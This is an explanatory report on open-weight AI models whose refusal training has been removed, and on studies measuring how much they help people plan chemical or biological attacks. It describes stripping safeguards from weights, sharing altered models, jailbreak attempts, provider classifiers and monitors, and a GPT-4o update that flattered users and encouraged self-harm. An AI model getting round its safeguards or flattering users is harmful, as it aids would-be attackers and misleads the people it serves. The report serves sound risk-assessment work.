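# Open-weight AI models with refusals removed, and the help they give to people planning mass-casualty violence

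## Open weights, refusal training and what its removal changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and change it. Developers train most language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decline dangerous requests, including requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Someone who has the weights can undo that training, producing a stripped model that no longer refuses but is otherwise more or less the same.

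Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over how much a model with its refusals removed adds to what a person planning mass-casualty violence could already do. The argument easily goes wrong when people confuse whether a model will answer with whether its answers can help. Distinguishing the two requires some understanding of what training does to a model, and in what order.

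### What training puts into the weights

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing nodes arranged in layers. A weight is a number that sets the strength of the connection between two nodes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes training as a repeated process in which the model makes a mistake and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. The model's knowledge builds up in the weights through these adjustments, without anyone entering it by hand.

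Training adjusts the weights in two main stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly text for a language model, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, using less computing power but much more human labour. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have people rate its outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Refusal training happens during post-training. If a polite refusal reliably scores higher than a useful answer to a dangerous question, the weights shift until the model refuses such questions.

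*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. So refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to a question and leaves most of its knowledge intact.

Ordinary hosted chatbots provide a rough check on this. Bengio and colleagues report that one initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attempts to get leading models to break their own companies' rules, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the answers were correct or useful. Clever prompting can't give a model knowledge it never had, so when such an attempt draws out accurate information, the model already had it. The main exception is knowledge the model never learned because the developer filtered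 it out of the training data, and whether that filtering holds up after release is a separate question.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Customers of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the provider's computers and get answers back, so refusal training is only one of several safeguards. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, the provider controls every point of access and can therefore put content filters around the model and enforce a usage policy. It can also keep logs, check who its customers are, suspend accounts and repair the model if it turns out to have a fault.

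A downloaded model has no provider watching. Whoever runs it can simply leave the filters off, and nobody sees what they ask.

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" because many supposedly open releases withhold the training data or the full code, which an outsider would need to rebuild the model or see how it was made. Someone who wants to misuse a model hardly needs these, since the weights are enough to run and alter it. Licences also do little to prevent misuse, because they restrain only people inclined to respect them. Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, forbids military use in its licence terms, but Özcan and colleagues recount allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

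Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why an open-weight model is harder to withdraw than a closed one. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was getting over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If evaluators had found equally serious problems in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file and published a better one, but existing copies would have kept working.

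A more drastic case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time. Two weeks later the government began to let it restore access. Anthropic could shut off access and later restore it because the models were closed, but a developer can't do this with published weights. In a July article about Anthropic, The Next Web noted that a business can withdraw a product but can't un-publish a file that is on thousands of other people's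 computers.

Although the release of a model's weights is irreversible, hosting sites can still take the model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual bad actors, though a motivated one may find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. Closed models are vulnerable too. Users talk their way past refusals, as the 60,000 examples show, and a thief could in principle steal the weights, although there was no confirmed public case of that as of December 2025. The main difference between open and closed models is what a developer can still do after discovering a mistake.

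Once a model is on someone else's computer, refusal training is usually the only remaining safeguard against it answering dangerous questions, and that training is fragile. Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's assessment is that people can do it quickly and cheaply, though almost any expense is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to train. Tampering with trained weights may also make a model slightly less capable overall. The Institute's more recent *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) is more guarded, stating that developers' late-stage protections can often be undone at low cost, but that the effort varies and isn't always clear.

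One person with the skill to disable a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone who downloads it. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards already exist, and that people share them. Bengio and colleagues say many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards themselves, but those with the motive can download an altered model without having the skill. Özcan and colleagues warn that a well-meaning user who adapts a model for a harmless purpose can also damage its safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

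### Why developers publish weights anyway

People publish weights for good reasons that have nothing to do with removing refusals.

Hardly any university could afford a leading model of its own, but published weights let its researchers study a model's internals and test it in ways no provider would allow on a hosted service. Casper and colleagues point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, independent safety researchers got a near-frontier system to work on. Much of what is known about how safeguards fail comes from this kind of research.

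Privacy is another reason. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' or clients' data to an outside company. It can also adapt the model to its own work. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of medical note-taking, legal drafting and languages that large providers serve badly. For poorer countries, open weights may be the only realistic way to help build AI rather than rent it.

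Other arguments for open weights are lower cost and independence from a handful of firms. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, relies mainly on these two. The signatories want to avoid paying top prices for routine tasks and being locked in to one supplier. Many of them also sell the chips, cloud services and software on which people run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Firm figures on what open weights are worth to an economy are scarce. Özcan and colleagues looked for them and had to rely on estimates for open-source software and open science in general.

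The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need strong models too, and gives the example of computer security, where many people examining an open model help to find and fix flaws. That argument is reasonable for software but doesn't by itself carry over to biology. Anthropic, which did not sign, worries that an attack with a disease agent might be prepared quickly while the defence against it would take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest here. It wants safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. The disagreement is then about how much a given model helps a given person to do harm, which people can at least try to measure.

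### Ability, willingness and outcome

Three different quantities hide in that phrase, and people mix them up constantly.

Capability is what the model can do at its best. Developers and outside testers measure it with exam questions and practical tasks. Willingness is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The term describes a tendency in the model's outputs and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. The outcome is what a person actually gets done with the model's help.

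Removing refusals makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but this helps the user only as far as the model's capability allows. A weak model without refusals answers everything and helps little. It may answer a hard question with a confident, fluent paragraph that is wrong, and a novice (a person without specialist training in the field) is poorly equipped to notice. Even leading models give confident wrong answers at significant rates, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such answers could conceivably leave a would-be attacker worse off than if they had not asked.

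Readers can therefore learn very little about the risk from a headline about an "uncensored" model unless it names the model. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that, among the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, some were about 400 times the size of others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a gap that large means that open-weight models pose very different risks. All of them could have their refusals removed, but only the strongest would then give much reason to worry.

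Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the limit directly by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its own threshold for high biological risk. That finding covers one model in the summer of 2025, and the limit rises whenever a better open model comes out. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

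There is a second gap, unrelated to refusals, between what a model can do and what a person achieves with it. On several benchmarks designed to resemble weapons-relevant work, the best models now come close to expert scores or beat them. Studies of people using models have had more mixed results. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier studies found little or no effect, a more recent one found substantial help, and the older results quickly became outdated as models improved. Benchmarks measure only the model's performance, while outcomes also depend on the person using it, how much of an answer they understand, and everything they have to do away from the screen. Experts still disagree about whether AI mostly speeds up people who already have the skills or enables people who don't.

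Even a model with its refusals intact will answer many questions whose answers somebody could misuse, because a good deal of science serves medicine and defence as well as attack, and a model that refused all of it would be useless to students and doctors. A person using a model with its refusals removed may therefore be much better off than with no model, but only slightly better off than with the original. Writers on both sides of the debate conflate these comparisons, though the first bears on whether to release the weights and the second isolates the effect of removing refusals.

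Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of success, or the speed or scale of what they can do, compared with the same person without the model. The baseline is what that person could do without the model being tested, for example by using the internet or models that are already available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing technology allows.

The marginal risk attributed to a new open model depends on the baseline. The model may look like a large step beyond a library and a search engine, but a small one beyond last year's open model, which is still on thousands of hard drives and always will be. Both comparisons can be right. But every release joins the baseline for the next, so a developer can truthfully report a negligible marginal risk each time while the total risk keeps climbing, a problem that Bengio and colleagues also raise. Most early experiments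 made the simpler comparison, between a language model and an internet search.

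## 2023 and 2024: first warnings, and tests against an internet search

One early experiment with a stripped model did not include even that comparison. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes how 17 people at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pretended to be terrorists trying to get hold of a dangerous virus. Each questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that year. One still had its refusal training. The other was a stripped version that the researchers had also trained on scientific papers, which did not make it noticeably better. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in biology. They had between one and three hours and could also search the web.

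The researchers told the participants, who were playing terrorists, to make their murderous intentions as obvious as possible. The team wanted to know what would happen with a future model whose refusals were nearly perfect, but no such model existed. Llama 2 reliably refused openly malicious requests, so it could stand in for that model if participants made only such requests.

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. The ordinary version refused almost everything they asked, while the stripped version nearly always attempted an answer, often after a line or two about ethics and the law. All but one of the participants found the stripped version much more helpful. Nobody got a complete plan, although the researchers judged that one person came very close. Participants lost a good deal of time to the stripped version's factual errors and citations of papers that don't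 exist.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that publishing the weights of 2023's models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that publishing those of future models would. They thought better refusal training wouldn't help, because anyone with the weights could undo it. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a set size, whoever commits the act, and requiring them to insure against that liability.

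### The missing group

No participant in the experiment used the internet alone, so it can't show whether someone with a search engine and no language model would have got just as far. It compares a model that answers with one that refuses, and on openly malicious requests the model that answers is bound to look more useful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early studies, found that a classroom exercise from earlier in 2023 also lacked an internet-only group. In that exercise, run by some of the researchers from the later experiment, three small groups of students without scientific training questioned several chatbots.

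This invited what became the standard objection, that the information is already on the internet in public papers, so publishing a stripped model that only repeats it adds nothing. Gopal and colleagues anticipated it and replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They said a model saves a non-expert from combing through dozens of pages, explains what they don't understand and helps them judge quickly whether an idea could work. They also argued that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy.

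The reply is logically sound. Even if a fact is online, a given person won't necessarily find it, recognise it and combine it with the other facts they need. But the reply also changes the claim into one about speed and ease. Testing that claim means measuring how much faster or better people do with a model than a comparison group does without one.

### Three controlled studies

Three organisations published studies in 2024 that included a comparison group with only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the study by RAND, an American policy research institute. Fifteen teams of three each played a hostile group in one of four scenarios and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 teams. In each scenario, one team had only the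 internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. This makes sense because an attack has to be feasible in both respects to succeed.

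Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams with a model scored 3.30. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. RAND's published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so the results are consistent with the models making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. No plan, with or without a model, reached the part of the scale that RAND labelled satisfactory.

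Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND ran three extra teams, all with models. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or AI, and they came last and third from last. The other team, whose members were highly experienced with language models, got the highest score of all 15. That score is somewhat inflated, because fewer experts marked the team's plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the result to diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model.

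Teams using one of the two models complained that it refused so many questions that they gave up and went back to the search engine. RAND was therefore testing capability and refusal training together, and its result can't show whether a model had no useful help to give or refused to give it. The difference hardly matters for a closed model whose refusals hold, but it matters a great deal for an open model because its refusals can be removed.

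OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, dealt with this problem for half of its participants. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, a closed equivalent of a model with its refusals removed. The students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version.

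Participants worked alone on five written tasks, in sessions of up to five hours. Experts who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. Participants with GPT-4 didn't finish any faster or rate the tasks as any easier. These findings count against the argument that AI models save time and effort, at least for GPT-4 on tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes each.

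None of the gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A team that runs many tests will get some positive results by luck, so the correction raises the standard of evidence for each one. According to Walsh (2024), who reviewed the RAND and OpenAI studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the choice to apply the correction drew public criticism because the result would otherwise have been significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was true for total accuracy considered alone.

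The correction is a standard scientific precaution against false alarms. But OpenAI was trying to build an early warning system, and it argued that for this purpose missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It also conceded that a study with 100 people could detect only very large effects. Each of the four groups had only 25 people, so the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence about whether the gain of 0.88 was real.

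The gap between the biologists' gain and the students' could come from the removal of refusals, the groups' different levels of expertise, or both, and the study's design doesn't separate the two. Refusals or technical errors interrupted about 10% of the students' conversations and only about 1% of the biologists', and OpenAI noticed students spending time trying to get around refusals.

The third study is the only one of an open-weight model. Before publishing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the control teams had only the internet, while the others also had the model, with web search, the ability to run code and a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific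 papers. Experts scored the plans on criteria including accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and Meta combined their scores into one. Meta found no significant uplift from the model, either overall or in separate analyses by model size and by chemical or biological scenario. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

Meta states that a preliminary study had shown the sample to be large enough. However, it doesn't report the number of teams, their scores or a margin of error for this test, although it does report the number of volunteers (62) for a cybersecurity test in the same paper. Readers therefore can't tell whether Meta ruled out a moderate effect or simply didn't find one. Meta also doesn't say whether the version the teams used still refused dangerous requests, which matters because the model's weights were about to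 become public.

At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed most of this evidence, along with a trial in which Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without fully reporting its methods. They concluded that the language models of the time didn't meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access. They added that an attacker needs more than information, and that no study had linked better access to information with real-world success. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, but their criticism of the studies' methods applies whether or not a study found uplift. The finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because at least the RAND and OpenAI studies would probably have missed one. Walsh thought both organizations had overstated their conclusions, because they tested planning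 and access to information but wrote about the risk of an attack.

Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in these early studies. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices entered a laboratory in the summer of 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on written tasks, novices with models from about that time were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The early studies remain useful mainly for their methods and for the argument they started about what a fair comparison is.

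### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to settle that argument by laying out what a complete case against open weights would have to contain. Their six-step framework is based on threat modelling, the method computer security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how.

1. Identify the threat. This means stating who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model, since a lone hacker and a state agency work very differently.
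2. Establish how much of this risk already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning that open models add something to the existing risk that the existing defences don't already take care of.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, by improving old defences or building new ones, possibly with the help of open models.
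6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier analyses of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete, including the paper by Gopal and colleagues. That paper clearly identified a threat but didn't establish the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

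The framework doesn't always clear open models of blame, even though the paper's 25 authors included people at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all favour openness. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders benefit from them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where open models had made abuse much easier and had already caused clear harm. The framework also allows other baselines. An open release can be compared with a closed one, for instance, but the result then depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work.

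The framework has limits, some of which the paper lists. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine whether to release a model, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It is harder to know what to do when the fourth step yields little evidence either way, as was the case for biology in 2024. People who favour release tend to treat missing evidence as a reason to go ahead. Their opponents answer that publication is irreversible, so the developer should have to show beforehand that the added risk is small. The six steps don't specify who has the burden of proof. The US government's review of open weights later in 2024 also used the concept of marginal risk and had the same problem.

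### The arithmetic of uplift

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of people who attempt some harmful project succeed without a language model and 2% succeed with one. The change can be described as a ratio, in which case the model doubles the chance of success, or as a difference, in which case it adds one percentage point. Both descriptions are correct, so a newspaper and a company press office could each choose the one they preferred.

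The ratio alone can mislead badly, since a rise from one in a million to two in a million is also a doubling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, and gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The ratio is still useful because it shows how strongly a model affects the people who have it, and it may carry over better from an artificial task to a real one. A report that gives the ratio should also give the starting point.

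Researchers trying to detect this doubling might recruit 75 people to work with the model and 75 to work without it. They should expect about 1.5 successes with the model and 0.75 without. About one time in ten, nobody in either group would succeed. Even if nobody succeeded without the model, six people would have to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant, and six or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 200 trials. The researchers are therefore practically certain to find "no significant uplift", even though the model doubles the chance of success.

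The researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. With 75 in each, they would have that chance only if the model raised the rate from 1% to about 13%. OpenAI's groups each had fewer than 75 people.

One way around this, which the early studies used, is to have experts score each plan or answer on a scale instead of counting successes, so that even participants who fail contribute some information. This makes a trial more sensitive, but someone then has to decide how much a point on the scale matters.

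### When uplift is meaningful

OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it didn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Amazon, proposed a full set of answers in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) and tried them out in a study with 527 participants. Their framework illustrates the choices involved in defining a dangerous level of access.

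One choice is who the user is. For three of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the field. They left out complete beginners, who they thought couldn't act on a model's advice, and experts, who might manage without it. Both exclusions are debatable. A better model might well give advice that beginners can follow. The biologists in OpenAI's study gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, so a study that leaves out experts could miss some of the effect. Other companies set their thresholds for different users. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of company policies, OpenAI's threshold concerns "novice actors" and Anthropic's refers to people with an undergraduate-level background, so a model could cross one threshold but not the other.

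Another question is how accurate the help has to be. If ten people's scores rise by half a point on average, each person may have gone from 3 to 3.5, which would hardly matter, or one may have gone from 4 to 9 while the rest did not improve. OpenAI therefore also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more participants reached it with GPT-4 than without, though again the difference was not statistically significant.

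Gupta and colleagues look at averages, but count a gain as material uplift only if it is statistically significant after correction and amounts to at least 10% of the scale's range. On OpenAI's scale, which ran from 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, so the biologists' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short. The gain must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve a plan they already have. By this standard, the model Amazon tested provided material uplift for one of the four kinds of weapon. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model until it no longer did. The 10% threshold is a convention. Nobody has shown that a plan becomes dangerous at that point, and a different threshold could have changed the result.

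The same help matters more when more lives are at stake. Amazon's study considers only attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, the acquisition and transfer of weapons material. This keeps the threshold focused on mass violence, but the study would not detect a model that helped with many smaller attacks.

The number of people who use the model for harm matters as well. In its simplest form, the extra harm to expect is

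extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of attempts, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and H is the harm that a successful attempt does. Note that the difference appears here and not the ratio. With the invented figures from before and 100 casualties per success, 20 attempts would produce 20 extra casualties on average, and 200 attempts would produce 200. A trial measures only the part in brackets, or rather some stand-in for it.

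The formula also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try. Gopal and colleagues thought it would, since people attempt what looks feasible. If attempts rose from 20 to 40 and the chance of success rose from 1% to 2%, the expected number of successes would rise fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8. No trial can measure the change in attempts, because the researchers tell every participant what to attempt.

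### Whether earlier models belong in the baseline

The remaining choice, and the most disputed, is whether the comparison group may use earlier AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two options "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines. A pre-AI baseline allows only technology from before modern AI systems, such as that of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

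Bengio and colleagues object to a post-AI baseline because small increases in risk add up. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed without a model, that each year's new open model raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, and that developers agree not to release anything that adds more than 0.5 points to the existing rate. After ten releases the rate is 3%, though every developer has kept the agreement. If the limit had been measured from the original 1%, the third release would have exceeded it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, calls this "risk creep".

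*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument most strongly about open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so each open release permanently raises the baseline against which developers measure the next. The paper accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous release.

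Defenders of the post-AI baseline reasonably reply that if last year's open model already gives an attacker the same help, withholding this year's model protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have used similar reasoning in their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies referred in some way to rivals' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI, for instance, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, stayed more protective than the other developer and didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A capable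 open-weight model seems the most likely trigger for such a clause, because nobody can enforce its safeguards.

The reply works only if the comparison is right, and Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it will be. Companies struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, let alone a competitor's. Two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, so a new model can add risk even if it is no better overall. For some kinds of harm, the risk also grows with the number of users. The developer of an open model can also wrongly conclude that it adds no risk because a closed model is equally capable. The closed model still has its provider's safeguards, so the open model should be compared with what an attacker could actually get from the closed one.

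A correct comparison with the models people already have can show whether to release one particular model, but the objection is about whether the total risk has become intolerable, which has to be judged against a fixed baseline. In the invented example, refusing the tenth release would prevent only 0.2 of the 2 points that had built up, so the total needed attention several releases earlier. A developer could report both figures with little extra work beyond adding a comparison group. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they are using, and prepare to bring the total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

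Developers and researchers do not use a consistent baseline for measuring uplift. Amazon's 2025 policy compared its models with publicly available research and "existing tools", which might or might not include other models. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants without the model had only a traditional search engine. Microsoft's 2025 policy included the open-weight models then available in the baseline, and Meta's 2026 policy lists existing AI alongside textbooks and the internet. The same model, with the same capabilities, could therefore show material uplift under Amazon's test and none under Meta's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established practice in other industries, where safety managers estimate the level of risk before and after precautions rather than the difference from a changing baseline.

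*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still finds that most evaluations of open models do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. It proposes basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. Open models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below it would get a simplified check. This would direct effort to the models most likely to add something new. But closed models keep improving, so a developer could qualify an unchanged model for the simplified check just by delaying its release.

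## 2025: testing a model's worst case before release

In the spring of 2025, language models overtook specialists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Researchers mainly from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong and how to fix them. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, aiming for ones that a web search wouldn't answer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, human experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities. All but one of the leading models tested beat the experts' average.

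Even with internet access, the experts scored about half as much as o3, which counts against the view that a model only repeats what people can already look up.

It was less clear what the result meant for an attack. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at what, if anything, eight AI companies had published about testing their models for biological risk. They thought the virology test was much more informative than the two other most common ones, one of which reminded them of a science quiz. But they argued that a low score on such tests is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, while a high score could mean that amateurs are starting to get serious help, or just that models are good at exams.

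The researchers who built the test wanted developers to keep the most sensitive virology abilities out of publicly available systems and offer them only to scientists at institutions with proper safety rules. Developers can do this only with hosted models, because publishing weights gives everyone the same file.

### Two precautionary decisions

Large AI companies have policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Two companies applied stronger safeguards under these policies within two months of each other, although neither was sure that its model had reached the threshold.

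Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company required stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Opus 4 clearly outscored an earlier model on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it applied the safeguards provisionally and said it might lift them later.

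Ho and Berg had trouble checking this from outside. In one of Anthropic's trials, for instance, the internet-only group scored 25%, and the company would have worried about a score five times as high, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't published the maximum possible score. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule this out.

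In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But OpenAI's earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT Agent was a little better. The company reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. It soon treated its next main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High too.

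This reasoning resembles the case against a post-AI baseline, but OpenAI applied it here to its own succession of closed models.

### Safeguards that need a provider

Most of the safeguards the two companies then added were outside the model. To block a narrow range of biological weapons content, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they pass. Slower checks looked for anything the classifiers had missed. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around the system and expected to fix them within days or weeks. OpenAI ran automated monitors over all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic and had specialists review suspicious accounts. It could ban users and, in extreme cases, inform the police. Both companies made exceptions for vetted scientists.

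These arrangements depend on the provider having repeated chances to notice somebody who is pursuing a weapon. Both companies assumed that such a person would have to keep returning to the model, over weeks or months by OpenAI's estimate. If the person downloads a model and runs it privately, no provider can see that use.

OpenAI also tested how often ChatGPT Agent's refusal training alone produced a safe response. On prompts that biologists with relevant doctorates had written to draw out dangerous help, it did so about 88% of the time, leaving the outer layers to handle the other 12%. These prompts were unusually hard, and the figure was 97% on a sample closer to what real users send. Even so, an open-weight model may let through some dangerous requests that a provider would catch, even before anyone tampers with it.

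Anthropic also tightened its protection of the weights, with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. Anthropic explained that anybody who got hold of the weights could use the model without its deployment protections. The same is true of anybody who downloads weights that a developer has published.

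A company that thinks a hosted model might be dangerous can still release it with stronger safeguards. If it thinks an open model might be dangerous, it has to choose before release whether to hold the model back, weaken it or accept the risk. The test it uses therefore matters far more for an open model.

### Why OpenAI altered its own model

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, 19 days after launching ChatGPT Agent. The accompanying study, which later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, begins by noting that developers typically assessed open models by reporting how often they refused unsafe requests. OpenAI granted that this was useful but objected that it describes only the released version, while a determined attacker can use a modified one. In the terms introduced earlier, a refusal rate measures willingness, which an attacker can change, and not capability.

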